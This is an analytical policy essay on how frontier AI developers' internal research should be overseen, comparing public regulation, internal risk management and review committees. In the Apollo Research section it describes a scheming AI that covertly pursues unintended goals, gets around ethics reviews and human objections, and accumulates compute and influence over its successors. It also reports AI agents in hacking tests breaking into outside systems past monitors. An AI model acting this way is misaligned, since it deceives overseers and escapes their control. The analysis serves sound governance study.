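In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. A very capable AI system could do much of their work. Developers have such systems before anybody else does, and perhaps only a few people in the company have unrestricted access. Outsiders cannot restrain the people who control the system without knowing what it can do, so according to the argument from power, some public body must know.

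Stix and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They expect an AI-assisted plot to leave less of a paper trail than ordinary corporate abuse, because it would need fewer human intermediaries. They also describe a slower route, in which a government comes to depend on one company's AI for advice and important operations, and power passes to the company without anybody planning it. Governments have so far been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. If AI systems learn to improve their own software, a company could pull far ahead without buying anything that outsiders would notice.

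This argument depends on more assumptions than the others. The AI would have to replace most of the people a plot needs, and rivals would have to have nothing comparable. The America First Policy Institute estimates the lead at two months, which would leave little time to exploit it. But both the institute and Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep more of their best work in-house, and the argument becomes stronger if the lead grows. Another objection is that a government with access to the most capable systems could abuse them too.

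### Apollo Research on AI behind closed doors

*AI Behind Closed Doors* appeared in April 2025, more than a year before the break-ins. It covers only very advanced systems and concentrates on two scenarios, one in which people secretly accumulate power and another in which developers lose control of the AI. It leaves aside theft and most kinds of misuse.

Loss of control begins when a company uses an AI system to automate its own research. Stix and colleagues start with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and suppose that the system cuts it to a ninth. Two yearly cuts to a third make a ninth, so the company now makes two years' progress in one. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. The company then uses each improved system to build the next, and human researchers have less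 and less time to check the results.

Suppose also that one of these systems is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a system told to improve AI research. It finds that ethics reviews and human objections slow it down, and training rewards it whenever it gets around them. It gradually obtains more computing power and influences the design of its successors, while the staff trust it with more because its results are useful. By the time anyone notices, it may be very difficult to take back control.

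In 2025 the evidence for this came only from controlled tests in which models schemed incompetently. The 2026 break-ins support the broader claim that unreleased models can harm outsiders, but they do not come close to either scenario.

To show that government oversight before release is normal, Stix and colleagues compare AI with other hazardous work in the United States.

| Work | What must happen first | Who judges whether it is safe enough |
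| --- | --- | --- |
| Possessing or using certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registration, with plans for security, biosafety and incidents | The Department of Health and Human Services |
| Research on small quantities of a new chemical | An assessment of health risks and a warning to everyone who may be exposed | The manufacturer |
| Test marketing of a new chemical | An application with all existing safety data and limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed | The Environmental Protection Agency |
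| Testing a new pesticide before sale | An application for a permit, with results from earlier tests | The Environmental Protection Agency |

The comparison refutes the idea that government should stay out of a laboratory until there is a product to sell. It is weaker evidence of how common such oversight is, because Stix and colleagues chose cases in which a regulator was already involved. The cases also don't all favour a permit. For small-scale chemical research, the manufacturer makes its own assessment and must warn the people exposed, which is closer to what the argument from consent requires than a licensing system is.

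The recommendations are milder than the scenarios might lead one to expect. There are five:

- Developers should extend their safety frameworks to internal use, and test for scheming before they put a model to work.
- They should write rules on which staff and which AI systems may use a model, and for what.
- An overseeing board, advised by an internal team, should decide whether internal use goes ahead.
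- Developers should share test results and safety documents with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.
- Developers and governments should plan together for disasters.

The board could consist of independent experts appointed by the company or, as the danger grows, of government officials. Stix and colleagues caution that an outside board can fail if someone else can overrule or dissolve it, and cite the history of OpenAI's previous board. They also suggest that governments could make cooperation attractive by offering developers help with security or access to energy in return for information.

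These recommendations would leave companies in charge of the process and give the public only a general outline of the rules, partly because more detail might intensify the race between companies. By the definitions used here, this is institutional governance with some accountability to government agencies. It would become public accountability if an agency could veto a company's decision, as Stix and colleagues suggest for the most dangerous cases. They say stronger government intervention may be necessary later, but do not specify what form it would take.

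### Civil liberties and the state

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, approaches the debate with concerns about democracy and rights. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A week earlier, before the Senate hearing, Toh (2026) had urged the government in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Such an inquiry would have to look beyond one company's mistakes.

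Civil-liberties advocates also worry about what the state might do with AI. In a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) asked people who discuss AI in cybersecurity to specify which uses they mean, such as using general-purpose models to compile all possible information on citizens. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that language models increase the danger of surveillance because they make it quicker to analyse data on large populations and infer people's beliefs. It describes the Trump administration as openly willing to use the government's powers against opponents. If that is right, giving security agencies early access to every powerful model could increase the risk that they abuse their power against the public, even if it helps protect the public from companies.

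The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes letting officials hold up AI development at any point. It predicts that such a choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the orders of June 2026 show how fast a government can use such power. After the government told Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, the company cut off every user. The government lifted most of the restrictions within three weeks, and the public knew the wording of the original order only from a reported leak. The institute would prefer that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, continue to evaluate models before release with the companies' cooperation. That would avoid the choke point but do little about risks that arise during research.

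### Which public body, and how well it would act

Someone who accepts all five arguments still has to choose a public body, and American proposals differ widely. Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* (2026) reports on experts who want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a dangerous action that its developer did not intend, while Senator Mark Warner would have the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI agents. Those standards would include tamper-proof logs, which would help investigators, but writing standards would not itself hold anyone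 to account.

*How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a plan the White House has reportedly considered for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body might attract people who understand the technology, but it would bring back some of the conflict of interest that public accountability is meant to remove.

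Proposals for public accountability do different things, and no single one does them all. Courts can make companies pay for harm, but only after it happens and only if someone traces it to them. An investigator can find out what a company missed or left out. A licensing agency can stop work before it causes harm, though licensing causes delays.

The five arguments show what is wrong with leaving the decision to managers, but none of them shows that the chosen body would act well, either. A regulator could still be slow, ill-informed or partisan. In July 2026 technology companies and policy groups were complaining about secrecy in the American government's assessments of AI, and Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, found an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. In October the administration had still not published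 its framework for advanced models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer that must satisfy unpublished rules answers to the government, but the public cannot judge whether either of them is doing its job. The argument from secret power also applies to a security agency as much as to a company, so anyone who wants the NSA to examine unreleased models should explain who will question the agency.

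## The case for internal risk management

Even a powerful regulator would depend on the developer's own staff to isolate the machines, read the alerts and stop a test that went wrong. Almost everyone in this debate therefore accepts that internal risk management is necessary. They disagree about whether it is also sufficient, so that outside supervision would add delay and danger but little safety. Few people say outright that it is, but there are several good arguments for leaving most decisions to the company, and some come close to that conclusion.

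### Knowledge and speed

Insiders know things about a research system that an outsider would take months to learn. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, warns that outside auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them research in progress, and an audit usually covers a single point in time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that outsiders who don't know a company's safety culture struggle to tell whether its controls work in practice.

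But the argument from expertise works only if a company can reliably get what its staff know to someone who will act on it. OpenAI's staff had noticed a good deal by early July 2026, but the people leading the response did not know all of it. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures but left known weaknesses unpatched until attackers used them.

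Insiders can also act within hours. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and its agents were inside Hugging Face four days later. News of the Medicare breach took more than twice that long to get from an inbox to the Australian prime minister's office. Wallsten (2026) argues in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that AI's abilities are advancing faster than any institution can describe them, let alone regulate them.

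In an emergency, the people on call have to act without asking permission. But most decisions about risky research are not made in emergencies. A developer can plan a hacking test weeks ahead, and OpenAI had about six weeks between its first warning in late May and the break-in. Even people who have to act quickly should explain their decisions afterwards.

### Candour and secrecy

Staff will probably report more mistakes if they don't expect their reports to end up in a newspaper or in court. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a Responsible Scaling Officer. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added more reporting channels in early 2026, along with a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Gomez and colleagues explain that such reports are both valuable and sensitive: interviews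 and incident records show how staff bend or bypass controls under pressure, which no policy document can show, but they would do the company great damage if they became public.

However, a company can promise not to punish the person who reports an error and still publish the error. Anthropic did so with its search for incidents in July. Secrecy does not guarantee candour either. In the wiki case, unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

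Another reason to keep records internal is that thieves and competitors also read what companies disclose. The risk depends on the information. Gomez and colleagues judge that organisation charts and policies carry little security risk. A description of how a control works could help an attacker get round it, and logs, test results and model weights are the most dangerous to share. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) divides information about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Its framework covers private reports to regulators as well as public documents, so a developer can share information with regulators without publishing it.

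Even very sensitive material can go to a few outsiders under tight conditions. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a published register of decisions gives competitors information about governance, not capabilities. The need for secrecy is a strong argument for withholding model weights and detailed test methods, but a weak one for withholding who approved a test.

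### Rules and regulators

Developers also argue that detailed rules go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which protections will then be enough. Anthropic would rather have developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, and let them choose the evidence.

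Anthropic's first year under its original policy gives this view some support. The policy called for tests every three months, and one round finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve the tests. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It then extended the interval to six months, a large change after a three-day delay. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026 it published five versions of the policy, far faster than legislatures usually amend laws. Wallsten adds that a premature rule can do lasting damage in a fast-moving field, because investment and talent move towards whatever the rule favours.

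But a company that can revise its rules quickly can also loosen them when they become inconvenient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Outside rules need not be so detailed that they soon become outdated. A duty to keep records of decisions, or to tell victims promptly, would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

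One argument against relying on regulators is that they may lack expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that when American bank regulators revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models in 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because it was new and changing fast. Public bodies can also be politically fragile. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, describes how the US AI Safety Institute lost its mission within eighteen months of its creation. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary called its earlier work "censorship".

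Industry may capture the bodies that survive. Wallsten cites the political economist Steven Callander, who describes the regulation of a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before companies gain enough political power to shape the rules. This is a good reason to worry about capture, but also a reason for policymakers to act early.

Companies' own safety teams can be fragile too. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and merged it into other groups. Wallsten calls the evidence for relying mainly on self-governance "thin" and does not conclude that companies should govern themselves. Wallsten proposes an independent institute of about fourteen scholars to study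 how to govern AI development.

### The three lines

None of these arguments helps a company whose internal controls exist only on paper. The usual design for a serious system, which is common in finance and aviation, is the three-lines model. In Schuett's version for AI developers, the lines are:

- **Research teams**, who do the work and own its risks. At a medium-sized laboratory, responsibility starts with the research lead and ends with an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives.
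- **A separate risk function**, including legal and compliance staff, which helps the research teams and challenges their judgement.
- **Internal audit**, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reissued its Three Lines Model in July 2026 with boards as the main audience. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) also repeats a warning that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line work, such as risk management, needs safeguards to stay independent.

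The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. A survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may be wrong.

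Critics of the model say that risk staff work too closely with the people they are supposed to challenge, and may not realise that those people choose what they see. Dividing responsibility among three groups can also bring back the problem of many hands. Even established companies struggle to make the groups work together. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system for doing so.

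### One experiment from proposal to review

The research lead in the earlier example wants to run a reduced-safeguard model for a week against practice targets. In a company with three working lines, her test would go through six stages, and a manager could weaken the process at any of them.

| Stage | What should happen | Where a manager can override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The research lead writes down the purpose of the test, which safeguards will be off, what the machines can connect to and who owns the risk | She can call the test a routine repeat of an earlier one and avoid a full review |
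| Risk rating | She estimates how likely and how serious an escape would be, and the risk function makes its own estimate | Her superior can adopt the lower estimate |
| Approval | The risk function recommends going ahead, stopping or adding conditions, and an executive decides | The executive can reject the recommendation |
| Monitoring | Someone outside the team confirms that the monitors work before the test starts, and watches it | A manager can let the test start without them |
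| Escalation | On-call staff pause the test after a serious alert, and a senior safety officer decides whether it may restart | A manager can declare the alert harmless or order a restart |
| Review | Internal auditors compare events with the proposal and report to the board | Managers can limit what the auditors see or ignore their recommendations |

Companies' official approval processes often let leaders override safety advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The power to override advice can be reasonable, since advisers can be wrong and somebody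 has to decide, but it becomes a defect if the leaders need not give a reason or the board hears about the override too late.

Some developers have extra checks on safety decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it is based partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the company's model adds to the risk that already exists. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general secured.

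Overrides at the monitoring and escalation stages are harder to see, because a control can fail without anyone openly overruling anyone else. The OpenAI staff who let the tests continue in June, for example, may not have thought they were accepting a risk on behalf of other companies. Outsiders can seldom tell how often this happens. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about decisions on internal use than about releases, and that some researchers suspect such decisions may have hardly any internal governance.

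### Internal audit at AI developers

Gomez and colleagues set out how an AI developer could build the third line. Its auditors could work at three levels, checking whether tests of a model measure what it can really do, whether access controls, logs and monitors work, and whether the right people approve, escalate and override decisions. An audit of the monitors before the July break-in would probably have been the most useful, since it might have found that they did not cover the hacking evaluations.

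Audits of models are expensive and go out of date quickly. Audits of company governance are cheaper and stay accurate for longer, because lines of authority change slowly. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits as a baseline, more frequent ones after serious incidents, and automated checks where possible. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about as long as passed between OpenAI's first warning and the break-in. Internal audit can find a weak control before a test starts, but it is too slow to stop a test that is going wrong.

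Choosing between internal and external auditors involves a compromise. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". Employees who recently helped design a control should not audit it. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material, and it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists. If the company withholds technical evidence, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

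With a good audit function, an executive could still overrule the risk staff, but an auditor outside the executive's control would tell the board. How much this achieves depends on the directors, who may want the experiment as much as the executive does.

### Company ethics boards

Some companies also have an ethics board, which advises management on risks to society or supervises how it handles them. Some boards are made up of employees, such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which recommends whether projects should go ahead. These boards hear more about what the company is doing, but management can dismiss their members or abolish them. Outside members are more independent but know less about the company, and they usually serve part-time. A company can protect them with fixed terms and guaranteed funding. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions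 about content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms, and Meta pays for the board through a trust that it funds several years ahead.

Poor appointments can quickly ruin a board. In 2019 Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. A board with good members may still have no power. In 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Such resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people most willing to object.

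A contract can oblige a company to follow a board's decisions, but a company that breaks the contract will usually just owe compensation. Rights under company law are easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds special shares that let it elect directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. These powers are substantial, but the trust is unlikely to hear about a one-week hacking test before it starts.

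### Testing whether staff understand the research

The argument from expertise assumes that insiders understand their own work, which is becoming less certain as AI does more of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it.

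The auditors first learn how the company works, much as new technical staff would, and then follow its projects. They choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, either at random or because nobody seems to have looked at it closely. The team gets short notice of a meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. For each important part of the design, code and research process, at least one member must show a thorough understanding. They need only be familiar with the results, and need not explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that.

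A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, so staff can admit ignorance without risking their jobs, while the company still faces consequences. This is a good answer to the argument from candour, which holds that protecting staff is a reason to spare the organisation too.

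The auditors would not need to examine every project. If a fraction *f* of the company's projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming failures are independent. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing projects at random.

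A study by Bodkin and colleagues of code changes in more than 2,000 public AI projects offers evidence that attention is falling. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines fell by 54% for changes with no sign of AI use. For changes made with AI, it ended 64% below the 2024 level. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before across more code. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The study gives reason for concern about public projects, but it cannot establish how well staff at the leading developers understand their private work.

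No developer has yet tried a comprehension audit, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not require the company to stop anything. They prefer outside auditors because managers could press internal ones to pass a team before a planned release. Even with outside auditors, the company's engineering and research leaders would be responsible for enforcing a pause, so the people with the most to lose from a delay could still override it.

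### Why necessary does not mean sufficient

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat internal risk management as essential. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still describes its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements.

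Anthropic, however, concedes that a company's own policy is not enough. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate. Its reason is that if a careful developer pauses while competitors continue with weak protections, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates the precautions it plans to take alone from those it would take only if competitors did the same. Better internal management at one company cannot solve this problem, but an agreement among companies might, if each could check that the others kept to it.

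Internal risk management also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will hear what a company finds. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review but took weeks to tell Australia.

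## The case for review committees, and the objection from research freedom

Even good risk management inside a company usually leaves the decision with people who want the experiment to go ahead. Universities have dealt with the same problem for decades by setting up review committees. A scientist who wants to test a drug on patients or alter a virus usually needs a committee's approval. Supporters of review committees think a researcher who wants to run a dangerous AI model should need approval too.

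Members of a review committee work close enough to the research to understand it but have no stake in its results. They also judge one experiment at a time, so nobody has to write one rule for every kind of AI research. Opponents reply that committees are slow and hard to limit to dangerous work, and that scientists should be free to pursue questions a committee dislikes.

### Human-subjects boards and biosafety committees

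*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces the history of the two most relevant models. One is the human-subjects board, which protects people who take part in studies and is called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK. These boards spread after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers watched syphilis progress in Black men for 40 years without outside review.

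In the mid-1970s biologists called for a voluntary halt to research that combined DNA from different organisms, because they could not foresee what they might create. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for this work in 1976, and research institutions set up biosafety committees to apply them. By September 2019 federal offices had registered 1,362 biosafety committees and 11,913 boards that review research on human subjects.

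| | Human-subjects board | Biosafety committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers review | A systematic study of people, meant to produce general knowledge | Work with artificially combined or synthetic genetic material |
| Who sits | At least five people of varied backgrounds, one of them from outside the institution | At least five people with relevant expertise, two of them from outside |
| What it can forbid | Studies that put participants at unreasonable risk or do not properly obtain their consent | Experiments above a set level of risk; the most dangerous also need NIH's approval |
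| What the public can see | Registries give the location, length and funder of clinical trials | Members' names and the minutes of meetings |

A human-subjects board asks whether a study treats its participants properly, while a biosafety committee asks what might escape from the laboratory and how much damage it would do. The biosafety committee's concern is also the main worry about an AI model under test.

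Biosafety committees also have a clearer way of matching scrutiny to danger. They sort organisms into four risk groups and experiments into six levels of review. A laboratory can buy genetically altered mice without approval. It needs the committee's approval before it tests a modified microbe on animals under stricter containment. It needs approval from both the committee and the director of NIH before it gives a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control the disease it causes.

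Since June 2025, outsiders have been able to see some of this work. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told institutions to post the minutes of biosafety meetings online as soon as the committee approves them, and NIH began publishing the members' names. According to UCLA, an institution may black out sensitive or proprietary information but not the name of the scientist in charge.

Committee minutes can leave out the reasons for a decision. In minutes from June 2025, Nova Southeastern University (2025) recorded that five members voted to renew a project on an inhaled treatment and nobody voted against. The only entry under "discussion" is that one member had not yet arrived. An outsider can check that the committee met and voted, but would have to ask why it thought the work was safe.

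### Why human-subjects boards miss harm to society

A human-subjects board would probably never review the hacking test described earlier, because the test recruits no participants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), which describes a scheme at Stanford University, explains that AI research often falls outside these boards' scope because they exist to evaluate harm to human subjects rather than to society.

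The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, came to a similar conclusion in its 2022 report *Looking before we leap?*, after reviewing the literature and holding interviews and workshops with committee members and researchers. It judged the role and scope of most ethics committees, in companies as well as universities, insufficient for AI research. It also found that many committees fall back on data-protection law. Such a committee may ask whether a chatbot study stores its participants' names securely, but not whether the chatbot could help somebody commit fraud.

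Even when a study has participants, American boards must ignore some of its possible effects. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, an American research-ethics association, said that the regulations prohibit boards from considering downstream risks, meaning harm from later use of the findings. She attributes the tolerance of these risks partly to academic freedom and partly to a belief that scientific review would weed out bad research. Hurley thinks AI makes this arrangement harder to defend, because a system trained on records of an unjust society will reproduce the injustice, and often nobody can explain how it reached its results. She asks whether the prohibition should end.

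Removing it would help with some harms, such as the misuse of a published method. It would not bring the hacking test before a board, because a break-in during the test is a direct effect of the research and the test still has no participants. To cover research risk, a committee needs a different trigger for review, such as what the model can do and what it can connect to.

### Committees designed for AI

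Jordan chose biosafety committees as the best model for AI because they deal with the most uncertain science. Her committee would have at least seven human members, including AI experts and one person from outside the institution. As AI systems became more capable, another member would speak for them, much as vets speak for laboratory animals. Researchers would describe the system, its expected risks, its network access, its security and their publication plans. A public register would list projects, and a federal committee would help review the riskiest.

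The application form's question about networks is a good one, but applicants may answer it incorrectly. Anthropic thought its contractor's test machines were isolated, so it would presumably have written that on the form. A committee would have caught the mistake only if it had required someone to test the connection.

Jordan's risk groups have aged less well. They run from game-playing algorithms in group 1 to uncontrollable superintelligent systems in group 4, based mostly on how much a system interferes with people's welfare and ability to make decisions. Autocorrect belongs in group 2 because it might weaken people's spelling and grammar, so testing a new version could require advance approval. A model that breaks into computers doesn't clearly belong in any group. The design is still a proposal, and Congress would need to give its federal committee authority.

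At Stanford, researchers who apply to a major AI funding programme at the university cannot receive the money until they have completed its Ethics and Society Review. A panel reads each proposal and works with the researchers to reduce possible harm to society. Because the review is tied to the grant application, it covers projects without human participants too.

The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. In November 2024, Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* drew on five years of experience to advise the National Science Foundation, a federal funder. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals that closed in August, still required the review. The scheme's survival suggests that researchers can tolerate it. Whether it has prevented any harm is much harder to establish, because when a project changes at the proposal stage, nobody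 can know whether the original version would have caused harm. The panel also has no power over researchers who get their funding elsewhere.

The University of Oxford has tried to adapt its existing committees. Its central research ethics committee began reviewing its process in 2023 and held a half-day workshop with researchers and committee members in March 2024. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics Review of AI research* that the participants thought the existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI. They were less confident that review would be fast enough, since the best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work.

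The workshop produced seven recommendations, and Oxford is acting on several of them. It is setting up a register of AI studies and a panel of AI specialists to advise its committees, and is considering training for committee members. It is also monitoring applications to decide whether to adopt "rolling review", in which a committee returns to a project as it changes. Rolling review would suit AI experiments because researchers can replace a model or give it new tools in an afternoon.

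Oxford has not found a way to assess wider harm to society, the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified in a report Oxford's committee consulted. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to assess such harm. This is a reasonable suggestion for universities, since Stanford's scheme works through funding, but it is not much use for a company that pays for its own experiments.

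### How the United States oversees dangerous biology

American policy on dangerous pathogens gives some idea of what stricter review would involve. The main dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. They do this to predict how diseases will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered microbe could escape and cause an outbreak.

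The government issued policies on such work in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and in 2024 wrote a broader one to replace them. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended the 2024 policy before it took effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied until the replacement arrived. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

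The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research meets this definition if it could seriously harm society and either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of achieving one. The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible and helping it resist treatment.

Research that only might produce such an outcome has to pass through several stages:

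- The lead scientist states in writing whether the work could meet the definition.
- A committee of at least five experts at the institution, none with a conflict of interest, helps to assess the risks and benefits and to write a safety plan.
- A single federal review body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.
- The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan.

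If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding. The federal body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

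The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, which overstates its independence, since the funding agencies establish it and it advises them. Reason reports that biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the department that pays for the research, which would require an act of Congress. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, two bills introduced in March 2025 would have created an independent board with power over the funding of high-risk research.

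The policy's ban exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A team could therefore develop an AI model that designs a more dangerous virus, and the rules would apply only when someone proposed to make the virus. The White House has promised a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but monitoring is much weaker than review.

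NIH also wants biosafety committees to oversee research on all biological hazards to human health, not just on altered genetic material, under a draft policy it summarised in August (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports too minor to send to NIH. At present, people can use a freedom-of-information request to get the reports that NIH receives. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to disclose the Medicare breach on its website once staff had recorded it.

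### The objection from research freedom

Biology also provides the best evidence for the objection from research freedom. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all flagged projects stayed on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were halted in 2025, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. Scientists on those projects had been waiting since 2025, so a 90-day target for federal review was little comfort.

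Even people who favour strict oversight dislike the wording of the new US rules on risky pathogen research. In Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, says the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

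Some of this damage comes from bad drafting and late guidance, which a better government could avoid. But committees would still have a reason to be too cautious, because people will blame them for accidents they allow and will seldom hear about discoveries they prevent.

Committees also tend to take on more work. NIH praises biosafety committees for having "voluntarily expanded their roles" as new kinds of research appeared. Critics of human-subjects boards call the same tendency mission creep. Mission creep could be worse in AI, because almost every discipline now uses the technology. Participants in the Oxford workshop feared that committees would call projects high-risk just because they involved AI, such as one that used an AI model to help turn research findings into art.

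As applications increase, committee members have less time for each, and review can become form-filling. Kerasidou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers sometimes see ethics approval as a tiresome formality. Jordan reports that vague criteria lead boards to make very different demands, and that a lack of resources or proper appeals can drive frustrated scientists to flout the rules. If managers treat a committee's approval as proof that the work is safe, a committee that people evade may be worse than none.

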